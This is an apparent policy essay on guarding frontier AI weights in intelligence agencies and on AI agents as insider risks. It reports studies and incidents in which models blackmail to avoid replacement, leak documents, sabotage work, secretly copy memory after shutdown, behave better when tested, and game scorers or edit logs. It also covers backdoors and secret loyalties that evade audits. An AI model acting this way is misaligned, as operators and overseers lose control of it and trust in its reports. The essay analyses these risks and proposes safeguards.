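A breach in November 2026 is less relevant than it first appears. The CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, found that hackers had got into a system for analysing public information. Officials believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that year. Investigators did not know who was responsible, though some early signs pointed to China, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), which republished a New York Times article.

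This attack came from outside, and the sources said it did not put classified material at risk, so it provides no evidence about insiders and very little about classified networks. It does show that an agency's networks can differ greatly in security. Analysts of public information could also use a frontier model, but an agency that put the weights on an unclassified network for them would give up most of the advantages of holding the model itself.

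A well-run classified network is probably a safer place for weights than a company's ordinary servers. But the company keeps its own copy, so adding one at the agency makes the model easier to steal overall. If the agency hasn't modified the model and analysts can manage without it for two weeks, company hosting is the better default. The agency should hold the weights itself if it has trained them on classified reports, or if an interruption could endanger an operation.

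### Split custody

An agency and a company could also share control of the agency's copy, so that neither could move or run it alone. Britain and the United States shared control of Thor nuclear missiles in a similar way between 1958 and 1963. British crews operated the missiles, while an American officer held the key that armed the warhead.

For a model, the simplest method is to encrypt the weights and split the decryption key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key in 1979. If the key is the number 7, for example, the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7. The company gets the point (1, 10) and the agency gets the point (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and read off the key. A line through only one of the points could cross the axis anywhere, so neither party can learn anything about the key from its own point. Real systems use very large numbers and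 a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

The two sides must combine their shares of the key inside protected hardware, because anyone who sees the complete key can then use it alone. The hardware must also run only code that both sides have signed. Otherwise the agency's engineers could add a function that exports the weights, or the company's engineers could secretly install an altered update. Split custody therefore depends on confidential computing, which still had gaps in March 2026. No agency or company is publicly known to use split custody for a frontier model.

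Its main political problem is that a company whose share is needed to start the model can block it by withholding that share. The June 2026 presidential memorandum tells agencies not to allow this without government approval. The September ruling may add a legal risk for the company. According to the National Law Review, the government could now designate an ordinary software supplier merely because it can cut off access for non-payment. Half a decryption key gives a company a similar ability.

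A weaker version avoids most of this by keeping the company's share sealed inside the approved machines, so the agency can restart the model there at any hour without asking. Copying the weights to a new machine, or changing them, requires fresh approval from both sides. The agency can keep using the model in a crisis, and an administrator who wants to steal it needs an accomplice at the company. However, the agency can't retrain the model or remove a safeguard without the company's agreement.

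The agency and the company could also give a third share to another body, such as a court or an inspector general. In Shamir's example the third point would be (3, 16), and any two of the three holders could recover the key. The company alone could no longer block the agency, but the agency would still need the consent of one other holder.

None of this stops the company from running and copying its original model, so split custody is most useful for a version fine-tuned on classified reports. The company's staff may not have the clearances to review changes to that version, so the agency might prefer to give the second share to another intelligence agency. But both agencies would then answer to the same president, who could order them to combine their shares.

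## Could an AI system be the insider?

AI models increasingly work as agents, which complete tasks by opening files, running programs and sending messages with little human input. An agent needs an account and permissions to do this. It could misuse them, or help to copy a model, even if every agency employee is honest.

### The argument from access

Pistillo and colleagues make the case for treating AI models as insiders. Three of the four authors work for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Their argument has four steps:

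1. An insider risk exists wherever someone has authorised access and may do harm with it, even unwittingly.
2. Agencies now give models this kind of access. Some run on classified networks, and the Pentagon also lets agents that its staff build on its GenAI.mil platform work with its most sensitive unclassified data.
3. In tests, models have acted against their operators' wishes by leaking information, sabotaging work and secretly seeking extra permissions.
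4. Governments designed insider risk programmes for people, and most of the official definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel". The programmes should therefore expand to cover models.

The third step is the most disputed, but the argument needs only part of it. If unwitting harm counts, a model that mistakenly puts a secret paragraph in the wrong report is already an insider risk, even if it has nothing like a goal of its own. But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because models differ from employees in ways that change which controls work.

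Graves (2026) uses a narrower definition in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, where a model becomes a counterintelligence problem when it has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the agency believes. She compares such a model to Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who rose to run the section of British intelligence that worked against Soviet spies. She treats a wrong answer as an accuracy problem and a software flaw as a cybersecurity problem.

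The comparison may soon matter in practice. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers to help draft key judgements. A model in that role could distort an assessment just by leaving reports out. If the agency discovered this six months later, it would have to work out which judgements to reopen.

Graves's test is better for deciding what to investigate, because no agency can open a case for every wrong answer a model gives, but the broader definition is better for deciding what a model may access, just as it is when deciding what people may access.

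Martin and Mercer made a similar argument in Britain in 2025, with a shorter version in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. They divide personnel security into measures taken before someone is trusted, such as vetting, measures taken afterwards, such as monitoring, and foundations that support both, such as clear lines of responsibility. Most of the measures taken afterwards have a close equivalent for AI. Vetting has a looser equivalent, which is testing the model and examining its training data before giving it access.

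They also warned that an agent could accumulate permissions, as employees do when they change jobs. It might persuade a system manager that it needs more access to finish its work. They thought a model was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its operator was about to retire it, but experiments published later that year cast doubt on this.

### Simulated offices

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company, where it could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. In one scenario, it learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. In another, it worked for a military contractor, and a sender claiming to be a rival firm asked it for confidential blueprints.

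The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its instructions conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each model 100 times in each version.

| Version of the test | What the models did |
| --- | --- |
| Blackmail, with replacement and conflicting goals | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% |
| Blackmail, with replacement only | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs, four other models in none |
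| Leaking blueprints, with conflicting goals only | Every model leaked in some runs, from 4% to 100% |
| Neither replacement nor conflicting goals | No blackmail, and one leak by one model |

The last row suggests that the models misbehaved only when they had a reason to. The other rates are not estimates of how often a model would betray a real employer, because the researchers removed the honest options and revised the scenarios until Claude models misbehaved. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

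The leak test is the most relevant to an intelligence agency. Its standard version gave the model the main goal of serving American interests, an instruction an agency might well give. When Claude Opus 4 faced both pressures, explicitly telling it not to disclose confidential information reduced its leak rate only from 96 to 75 percent.

### Later models and the problem of test recognition

Anthropic said in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on this evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). A zero is less reassuring for a model trained on scenarios much like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 this way. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

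Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios. In its experiments, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on the scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. That method is more promising because the training is so different from the test.

Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. In one version of the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in an evaluation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that when researchers suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Sonnet 4.5, the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

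Lynch and colleagues also ran new simulations on models from six developers, 20 times per model. In a scenario about a disputed AI experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one run. Ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs, though most sometimes intervened without permission and told the team. In a scenario about a misleading safety claim, models sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs.

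In the leak scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found its own outside channels blocked. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee, played by another AI model, and helped her word a post for a chat channel shared with researchers at other organisations. Cutting an agent off from outside networks therefore doesn't fully contain it if it can still talk to staff who have access to them. The researchers who ran the tests searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these counts can't be used to rank the models.

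### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a difficult hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the test's tens of thousands of agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

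Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they found that the agents worked on ways to trick the test's automated scorer and could fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

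Outsiders have had only limited access to the evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, although their published report gives a range that starts on 26 June. The investigators say that, apart from omissions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

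There have been similar incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

None of this evidence comes from a classified network. The office tests used fictional companies and commercial models, while an agency may run a special version that refuses less often. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into software was part of their task. An analyst's assistant has a different task and usually fewer tools. A classified network also has no ordinary route to the internet, which makes an attack on an outside company much harder but doesn't protect the files inside.

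The incident shows that a leading developer failed to keep its agents isolated from one another during a test. It doesn't reveal how often an agent would misbehave in an intelligence agency, which no public study has measured.

### Which personnel measures work on a model

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if testing and monitoring fail. Apollo would benefit from more demand for testing, but the advice is sensible and resembles what agencies already do with people. The table shows how well the main personnel measures carry over to AI systems.

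| Measure for people | Equivalent for a model | How well it transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background investigation | Tests before access, and a check of the training data | Partly: tests are quick and repeatable, but the model may recognise them |
| Continuous vetting | New tests after every update or change of task | Well, if the agency tests updates as carefully as the first version |
| Need to know | Access only to the files and tools for the current task | Very well |
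| User activity monitoring | A record of every action, stored where the agent can't reach it | Well, but someone still has to review it |
| Two-person rule | Approval by a person | Well, but a second copy of the same model doesn't count |
| Prosecution | None | Not at all |

Limiting access is the most dependable measure because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. An agency can give an AI agent permissions for one task and revoke them an hour later, which an employee would find intolerable.

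Testing a model has an advantage over vetting a person, since an agency can test the model in thousands of situations and partly inspect its internal activity. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that translates some of this activity into words. In two Claude models, the translated activity suggested suspicion of a test more often than the models' answers did. But inspectors need access to the model's internals, and Hurel and colleagues rated such access as a high risk for theft. An agency that inspects its model more closely may therefore have to trust more people with that access.

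Logging an agent's actions is easy, but the Hugging Face incident shows that an agent may be able to alter the log. The agency should therefore send each log entry to a separate system as the action happens, just as it would for a human administrator.

A second model can't be fully relied on to read that log. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. Some cases were refusals to help run a surveillance system. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 percent of the time when told that a truthful answer would help train such refusals out of future models. A stricter definition of obedience cut this to 7 percent, mostly because the model then declined to answer.

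Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Intelligence agencies carry out surveillance every day, so they should have people check a sample of an AI auditor's verdicts, including cases the auditor cleared.

The biggest difference between AI systems and human staff is that AI systems can be identical copies of one another. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that two particular custodians both become disloyal in the same year is 1 in a million. Suppose two copies of one model approve each export, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a dishonest request that the model would wrongly accept. Both copies would probably accept it, so the risk stays close to 1 in 1,000. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another. This should help, but each of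 the 16 models in the 2025 tests leaked documents in some runs, so their failures are probably not independent.

The penalties that deter human insiders don't work on a model, which has no career or freedom to lose. The closest equivalent on Martin and Mercer's list of sanctions is decommissioning, the same threat that led to blackmail in the simulations. A person has to remain responsible for what an agent does, most naturally the official who approved its permissions.

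### An agent on the list of custodians

An agency might use an AI agent to maintain the servers that run its models. If the agent's account can read the weights or change who has access to them, the agency should include the agent in its list of those who can copy them. The allegations about the Accenture contractor, whose Claude tool reportedly had administrative access to a Pentagon network, suggest that an agent can gain such access without anyone adding it to that list.

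Nobody has a sound estimate of how likely an AI agent is to help with a theft. If the chance were 1 percent a year, adding one agent to a list of ten custodians who could each copy the weights alone would double the total risk of theft, from about 1 percent a year to 2 percent.

The list also has to include everyone who can instruct the agent. An analyst who can't open the folder of weights might ask the agent to move it. An outsider might get the agent to move it through a misleading document that it reads while working. In Anthropic's tests, some models leaked blueprints in response to an email whose sender they couldn't verify. The simplest protection is to let agents restart servers and report faults but leave any export of the weights to two people.

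### Can a model copy itself?

Pistillo and colleagues cite two studies of models copying themselves, one from 2024 by Alexander Meinke and others, and one from 2026 by Alena Air and others, titled *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. The 2024 tests were simulations in which models tried to copy files that only stood in for their weights. Such tests can show that a model will attempt the steps and has some of the skills, but not that it would get past the defences around a real frontier model, which normally has no access to its own weights.

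Copying an agent's memory is much easier than copying its model's weights. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned that its operator was shutting it down and backed up its memory files to a public site. When the operator told it to remove them, it secretly made another copy. Memory files contain an agent's notes and history, so someone could use them to start a similar agent on the same model. In an agency, the notes might be classified, in which case copying them to a public site would be a serious leak even if the weights were not copied.

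An AI agent may be able to escape supervision without copying anything. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The finding comes from a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, so it doesn't cover intelligence agencies or later models. A rogue deployment could run on the organisation's own computers, where an egress limit would not detect it. To find one, an agency would have to compare the programs running on its AI servers with the jobs its staff have approved.

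An egress limit would still help against an agent that tried to send out the weights. The agent would have to move the same large file as a human thief, and it couldn't carry the file out of the building on a drive.

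## Does restricting a model to a few people create its own danger?

Two-person rules and close audits work better when few people have access to a model. But each person an agency removes from the access list is one fewer who might notice and object if the others misuse the model.

Agencies faced this conflict before they had AI models. In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to collect some communications into and out of the United States without court orders. A 2009 report by five inspectors general found that until May 2003 only one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, knew about the programme. The colleagues who took over his work found serious flaws in his analysis. The Justice Department objected in March 2004, and the president changed parts of the programme. Limiting who knew about the programme may have helped prevent leaks,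 but for more than a year and a half it also excluded the lawyers who eventually objected.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. As before, assume that each person who can copy the model without help has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing it. Also assume that each person on the list has a 1 in 10 chance of reporting a serious abuse by the others.

| People on the list | Yearly chance of a theft | Chance that at least one person reports a serious abuse |
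| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 27% |

Nobody has measured the 1 in 10 figure. The last column also assumes that everyone on the list would see the abuse and decide independently whether to report it. A leader who picks the three most loyal people could bring the chance of a report close to zero.

### The argument about coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. This is the most extreme form of the danger, and they identify three risk factors for it.

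One danger is an AI workforce that is loyal to an institution's leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they may refuse. If obedient AI systems replace them, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. In an intelligence agency, an analyst might refuse to compile a file on an opposition politician. A model might refuse too, but whoever controls its training can make it comply.

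Another danger is secret loyalty. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies, who could direct one generation of models to make the next secretly loyal to them.

The third is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use an AI capability that nobody else can match or inspect. In one of the scenarios, a few officers are cleared to use the most advanced hacking capabilities. They use these to break into the AI system that advises the rest of the military and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. The access restrictions meant to protect the hacking capabilities leave only these officers able to use them for a coup.

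The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. According to the April 2025 paper, this would require capabilities far beyond those of the time. Models have since become much better at hacking, but there is no public evidence that any model has reached that level in all these fields.

### How exclusive is access in 2026?

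Exclusive access is the risk factor most relevant to an agency's access list. It creates a danger only if the model is far ahead of what others have, a few people are enough to use it, and they can keep that use hidden.

A large lead in hacking was most plausible in April 2026. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations at that time. Fortune (2026) wrote that one company was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced models, but also quoted an expert who thought it naive to assume that others couldn't soon match the model.

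Access has since widened. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June OpenAI had its own programme for giving selected defenders advanced hacking capabilities. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that month, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The US government also began to influence access when it decided who could use Mythos 5 again after the June suspension.

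On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 together with Fable 5.2. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos, the restricted version, therefore has an advantage only on requests that Fable's safeguards block. That advantage may be large in hacking, but several hundred organisations could share it.

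The gap may be wider inside government. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos in April. In June, technology leaders at other agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get it, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). An official who misused a hacking model could therefore have had better tools than the officials defending other government networks. A model that an agency has fine-tuned on its own secrets may have no equivalent elsewhere.

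It is partly true that using the model takes few people. One analyst can put a powerful model to work, and the July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of AI agents can take part in a hacking operation that no person planned. But someone has to maintain the servers, and the NSA reportedly needed Anthropic engineers to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. These people could witness misuse, but only if they can see what the model is doing, and an engineer who only maintains the servers may never see what users ask it.

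The premise that use can stay hidden is most nearly true in an intelligence agency, but even companies can use a model for some time before outsiders know that it exists. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it.

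California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally. Delaney and colleagues recommend that these reports include the number of people with each level of access. No public rule requires an intelligence agency to report the same numbers about its staff. The agency also classifies most of what it does with a model, so the public can't see that use by default, and whether anyone else can see it depends on who can read the logs.

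On the public evidence, no small group in an intelligence agency has the exclusive access that Forethought describes. This could change quickly if one developer pulled far ahead and kept its best model private, or if a government merged the leading projects. A merger would worry Forethought more if only a few officials could use the resulting models.

### How an insider could plant a loyalty

An insider might also change what the model does for everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a basic backdoor, in which a particular phrase or situation triggers a fixed behaviour, from a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model works out for itself how to advance someone's interests in many situations. They think current models are not yet capable of a sophisticated secret loyalty but may be soon.

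Outsiders can try to tamper with a model by planting text on public websites, where developers collect data for the first stage of training. But they can't control whether the developer keeps the text or what effect it has. The data for later stages is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. An insider can also find out how the developer checks the data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check the data for later stages less carefully because they expect attacks to come from outside.

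An agency that fine-tunes its own copy adds another of these later stages. The model's developer can give the agency a fingerprint of the delivered weights, which the agency can use to confirm that nobody has altered them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches. The agency can make a new one afterwards, but it only reveals later changes. If an engineer slipped doctored examples into the training data, the agency would fingerprint the altered model and treat it as the approved version.

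Few people can notice when something is wrong. The training data may be classified, so the company can't inspect it, and the agency may compartmentalize it so that most of its own staff can't see it either. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data checks between teams, but acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few researchers who know how the checks work.

Senior officials may find tampering easier than engineers do. Banerjee and Aarne point out that company executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews of their own conduct. The head of an agency could do much the same by citing an urgent operation.

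The proposed access controls would limit who can change training data and require several people to approve a model before anyone uses it. Tamper-proof logs would record who approved it, what tests it passed and how it was supposed to behave. Staff would also plant known bad examples in the data to see whether the filters catch them, and audit the model at each stage of training.

They also want the government to organise test attacks. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into a company's training systems, while private specialists would start with some access and try to tamper with a test model. In a 1997 precedent, NSA staff used publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in US military networks. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and could become compulsory for large federal contractors by its third year.

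The plan concerns AI companies, but an agency that fine-tunes models needs the same tests. People from outside the agency should run them, because its own testers may be reluctant to show that their director could tamper with the model.

### How well audits find planted behaviour

Researchers can test whether auditors would find a hidden behaviour by planting one in a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. The results were worse for some models that the researchers had trained more thoroughly not to confess.

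A real audit would probably be harder, because the investigator knew that there was something to find and needed only one correct guess in ten. An agency's auditors wouldn't know whether anyone had planted a loyalty in the model, and they couldn't accuse ten people in the hope that one was responsible.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a case closer to that of a corrupt official. They trained small open-weights models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician they served never found the loyalty. When the auditors did know, each standard questioning method revealed it in at most 17 percent of attempts.

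Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out doctored examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though it became less precise as the share fell. The training set contained about 60,000 conversations, which one person could read in roughly a year at two minutes each. An agency could therefore realistically check all of its own fine-tuning data, but not the trillions of words used to train the original model. Even a full check may miss something. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which doctored data looked innocent to a checker that knew exactly what to look for.

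The benefit to auditors of examining the model's internals is less clear. Banerjee and Aarne say this can often detect backdoors that questioning misses. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that examined the internals sometimes helped, but the best results came from questioning with better prompts. These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has published such a test on an intelligence agency's model. For now, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

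### Objections to the argument

Software alone can't take over a country, because a coup also depends on people's cooperation. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military coup in Ghana that left so many parts of society dissatisfied that the officers eventually handed power back. But he argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate, and that a coup may need only a loyal tenth of the armed forces if the rest do nothing.

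That reply depends on automated armies and government offices that don't yet exist on anything like the necessary scale, so the objection is strong when applied to a military coup in 2026. It is weaker when applied to a president who gradually removes the checks on his power, because he already commands the state and good intelligence and strategic advice would help him. It is weaker still when applied to ordinary abuse, because an official doesn't need soldiers to read a rival's email with a hacking model.

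A second objection is that an intelligence agency has good reasons for secrecy. If it revealed which software flaws its model had found, its targets would fix them. Forethought accepts that some information can't be public, but wants several trusted groups to have it, including legislators from all major parties and independent experts. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend that companies send details of their insider protections to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help a thief. An agency can therefore keep its targets and methods secret from the public while letting cleared people outside the small group of users see how that group uses the model.

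The hardest objection to answer is that wider access makes leaks more likely. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used it regularly since then, according to an unnamed person and documents that Bloomberg saw. A longer list of approved users would have given them more accounts to try.

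But people can use a model without a copy of its weights. The people in the forum could misuse Mythos only until Anthropic cut them off, whereas a thief with the weights could use it indefinitely. More users also create more opportunities for distillation.

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further and calls the current restrictions excessive. It argues that they concentrate power in a few companies while governments spend too little on strengthening the systems hackers could attack. Stronger systems would reduce the harm from any leak, but fixing them takes time. Forethought more cautiously proposes giving hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems, having several parties monitor them, and widening access later.

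### Separating copying from inspection

The conflict is sharpest when the same people get permission both to copy the weights and to see what the model is doing, but an agency can grant these permissions separately. Suppose 10 people can copy the weights, and another 40 can query the model or read its logs but can't copy anything. Under the earlier assumptions, the yearly chance of a theft stays at about 1 percent, and with 50 potential witnesses, the chance that someone reports a serious abuse is 99.5 percent. A two-person rule would cut the risk of theft further without removing any of the witnesses.

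The 40 people can still misuse the model or leak what they read, so the agency has to log their activity too. It should choose some of them from outside the users' chain of command, because a superior who is misusing the model could otherwise remove anyone who asks questions.

Overseers can do much of this work without the weights. They can repeat a question from the logs and check whether the answer has changed, or ask the same question about two politicians and compare the results. Forethought suggests that people who need a version without safeguards should reach it only through an interface that logs and monitors what they do. The same interface would also work for overseers.

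Overseers also need to know that they are testing the model officials actually use. An agency could show them a clean copy while a few officials used an altered one. A machine with suitable hardware can report a signed fingerprint of the weights it is running, which overseers can compare with the approved version. They should also be able to check that the agency's list of AI servers is complete, since an unlisted machine would never report its fingerprint.

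Just questioning a model is a poor way to find a secret loyalty, so at least some overseers should see the fine-tuning data. Giving them the data is safer than giving them the weights because it doesn't let them run the model elsewhere, but they need clearance for every compartment the data comes from. Auditors who want to examine the model's internals can send their tests into the secure area and receive only the results, after someone has checked that the results don't contain parts of the weights.

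If the model runs on a company's servers, the need to keep data secret may limit how much anyone can test it. The Indian Express reported that CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, has kept its Mythos experiments small because it doesn't want to send sensitive data to a system it doesn't control. If a model runs on an agency's own network, overseers can test it with real classified examples without sending them to the company.

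An agency can also buy critical systems from more than one developer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government staff have models from different companies check each other's work. If an insider had trained one model to leave a certain company out of its reports, a second model's reports on the same files would probably include it. Forethought recommends the same approach for developing military systems, and warns that a single national AI project would leave no independent model for comparison.

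Checking one model against another works only if the two stay independent. If one small team fine-tunes both on the same doctored data, both may leave out the same company. The agency should use separate teams, or keep one model as its developer delivered it. For classified files, the second model has to run on a classified network, so the agency may have to guard another set of weights.

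## Who can check the officials who control access?

Access lists, two-person rules and logs all depend on whoever has the authority to maintain them. The head of an agency can usually order an exception, choose who approves exports of a model, or tell an administrator to stop logging. The administrator may not know whether such an order is improper, because an urgent secret operation could require the same order. Someone outside the chain of command therefore has to be able to find out about such orders.

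### Accounts without records at the labor board

Daniel Berulis, who worked in the IT department of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), alleged in a sworn declaration that officials ordered staff to create accounts without logging them. The declaration is attached to Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which Elon Musk effectively led at the time. The NLRB handles disputes between US employers and unions and is not an intelligence agency, but this public allegation is unusually detailed.

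Berulis says a manager told him in March 2025 that DOGE staff would get accounts with almost unlimited power to read, copy and alter data, and that nobody was to keep a record of creating them. The board had more limited accounts designed for auditors, but using those instead was not open to discussion. Over the next few days, Berulis found a monitoring tool switched off, a gap in the logs, and signs that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the network. Someone at a Russian internet address tried more than 20 times to log in to one of the new accounts, apparently with the correct password, but the system blocked foreign logins. The board's head of IT security wanted to report all this to the government's cyber emergency team. Berulis says he and the security head were then told to drop the report, but he doesn't say who told them.

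Berulis's account of the order not to keep records is second-hand, since the manager was passing on what others had said. He also acknowledges that the missing logs make it impossible to prove what data left. An order to stop logging would cause the same problem in any investigation, because the evidence would never be created.

The board's spokesman denied the allegation, saying that DOGE had neither requested nor received access and that an internal investigation had found no breach (NPR, 2025). The White House replied that DOGE's work across the government had been public and transparent.

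A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) that, according to board officials, DOGE first contacted the board on 15 April 2025, the day after Berulis signed his declaration. Two DOGE staff were then formally assigned to the board, but they never collected their laptops, and GAO found no logins to their accounts between 16 April and 25 July. GAO did not examine March, the month the allegation is about, because the board's inspector general was already investigating it.

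The board had also deleted the two employees' accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so GAO couldn't verify what permissions those accounts had. GAO did check the login records of the main accounts that DOGE staff needed to reach the other systems. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which reproduces part of a WIRED article, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says the deletion left GAO with no way to confirm what board staff had told it.

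FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* reported the inspector general's investigation in May 2025, and WIRED reported that it was still open 14 months later. The inspector general has a staff of six. According to the NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the board had still not carried out her office's 2025 recommendations to review all privileged accounts every year and to log events fully. The board had also accepted a $600,000 cut to her office's budget, for which she had requested $2.3 million. She objected that she would not be able to maintain sufficient oversight, but the report records no attempt by the board to use the budget to limit her work.

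Nobody has publicly established whether the allegation is true. An intelligence agency would be harder to investigate because far fewer people could lawfully read a declaration like Berulis's.

### What the American checks can do

The table compares the main US checks on an intelligence agency. The third column describes legal access, which an overseer may lack the skills to use.

| Check | Main power | Can it inspect a model or its logs? | Can it stop anything? | Condition in late 2026 |
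| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors general | Investigate and audit their own agency | Yes, unless the agency head blocks the inquiry | No | Weakened by the dismissals of 2025 |
| Intelligence committees | Demand information and hold hearings | They can demand access, but the agency may resist | Only by changing the law or cutting funds | Working; a new Congress takes office in January 2027 |
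| Surveillance court | Approves surveillance and its rules | It relies mostly on what the government files | Yes, for surveillance it supervises | Working, although Section 702 has expired |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews counterterrorism programmes | It has access to classified records within its mandate | No | One member out of five, and no quorum |
| GAO | Audits for Congress | Only with the agency's cooperation, for much intelligence work | No | Its last confirmed head left in December 2025 |
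| Protected whistleblowing | Brings a complaint to an inspector general or Congress | No, but the employee may have seen the logs | No | Depends heavily on the inspector general |

Only the surveillance court can refuse permission in advance, and it has no general authority over where an agency keeps a model.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

The CIA, the NSA and ODNI each have an inspector general, who works inside the agency but reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general have a right to see agency records that is broad enough to cover usage logs and export approvals. But the CIA's director can block an inquiry by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, and the Director of National Intelligence has the same power at ODNI. Either official must then explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

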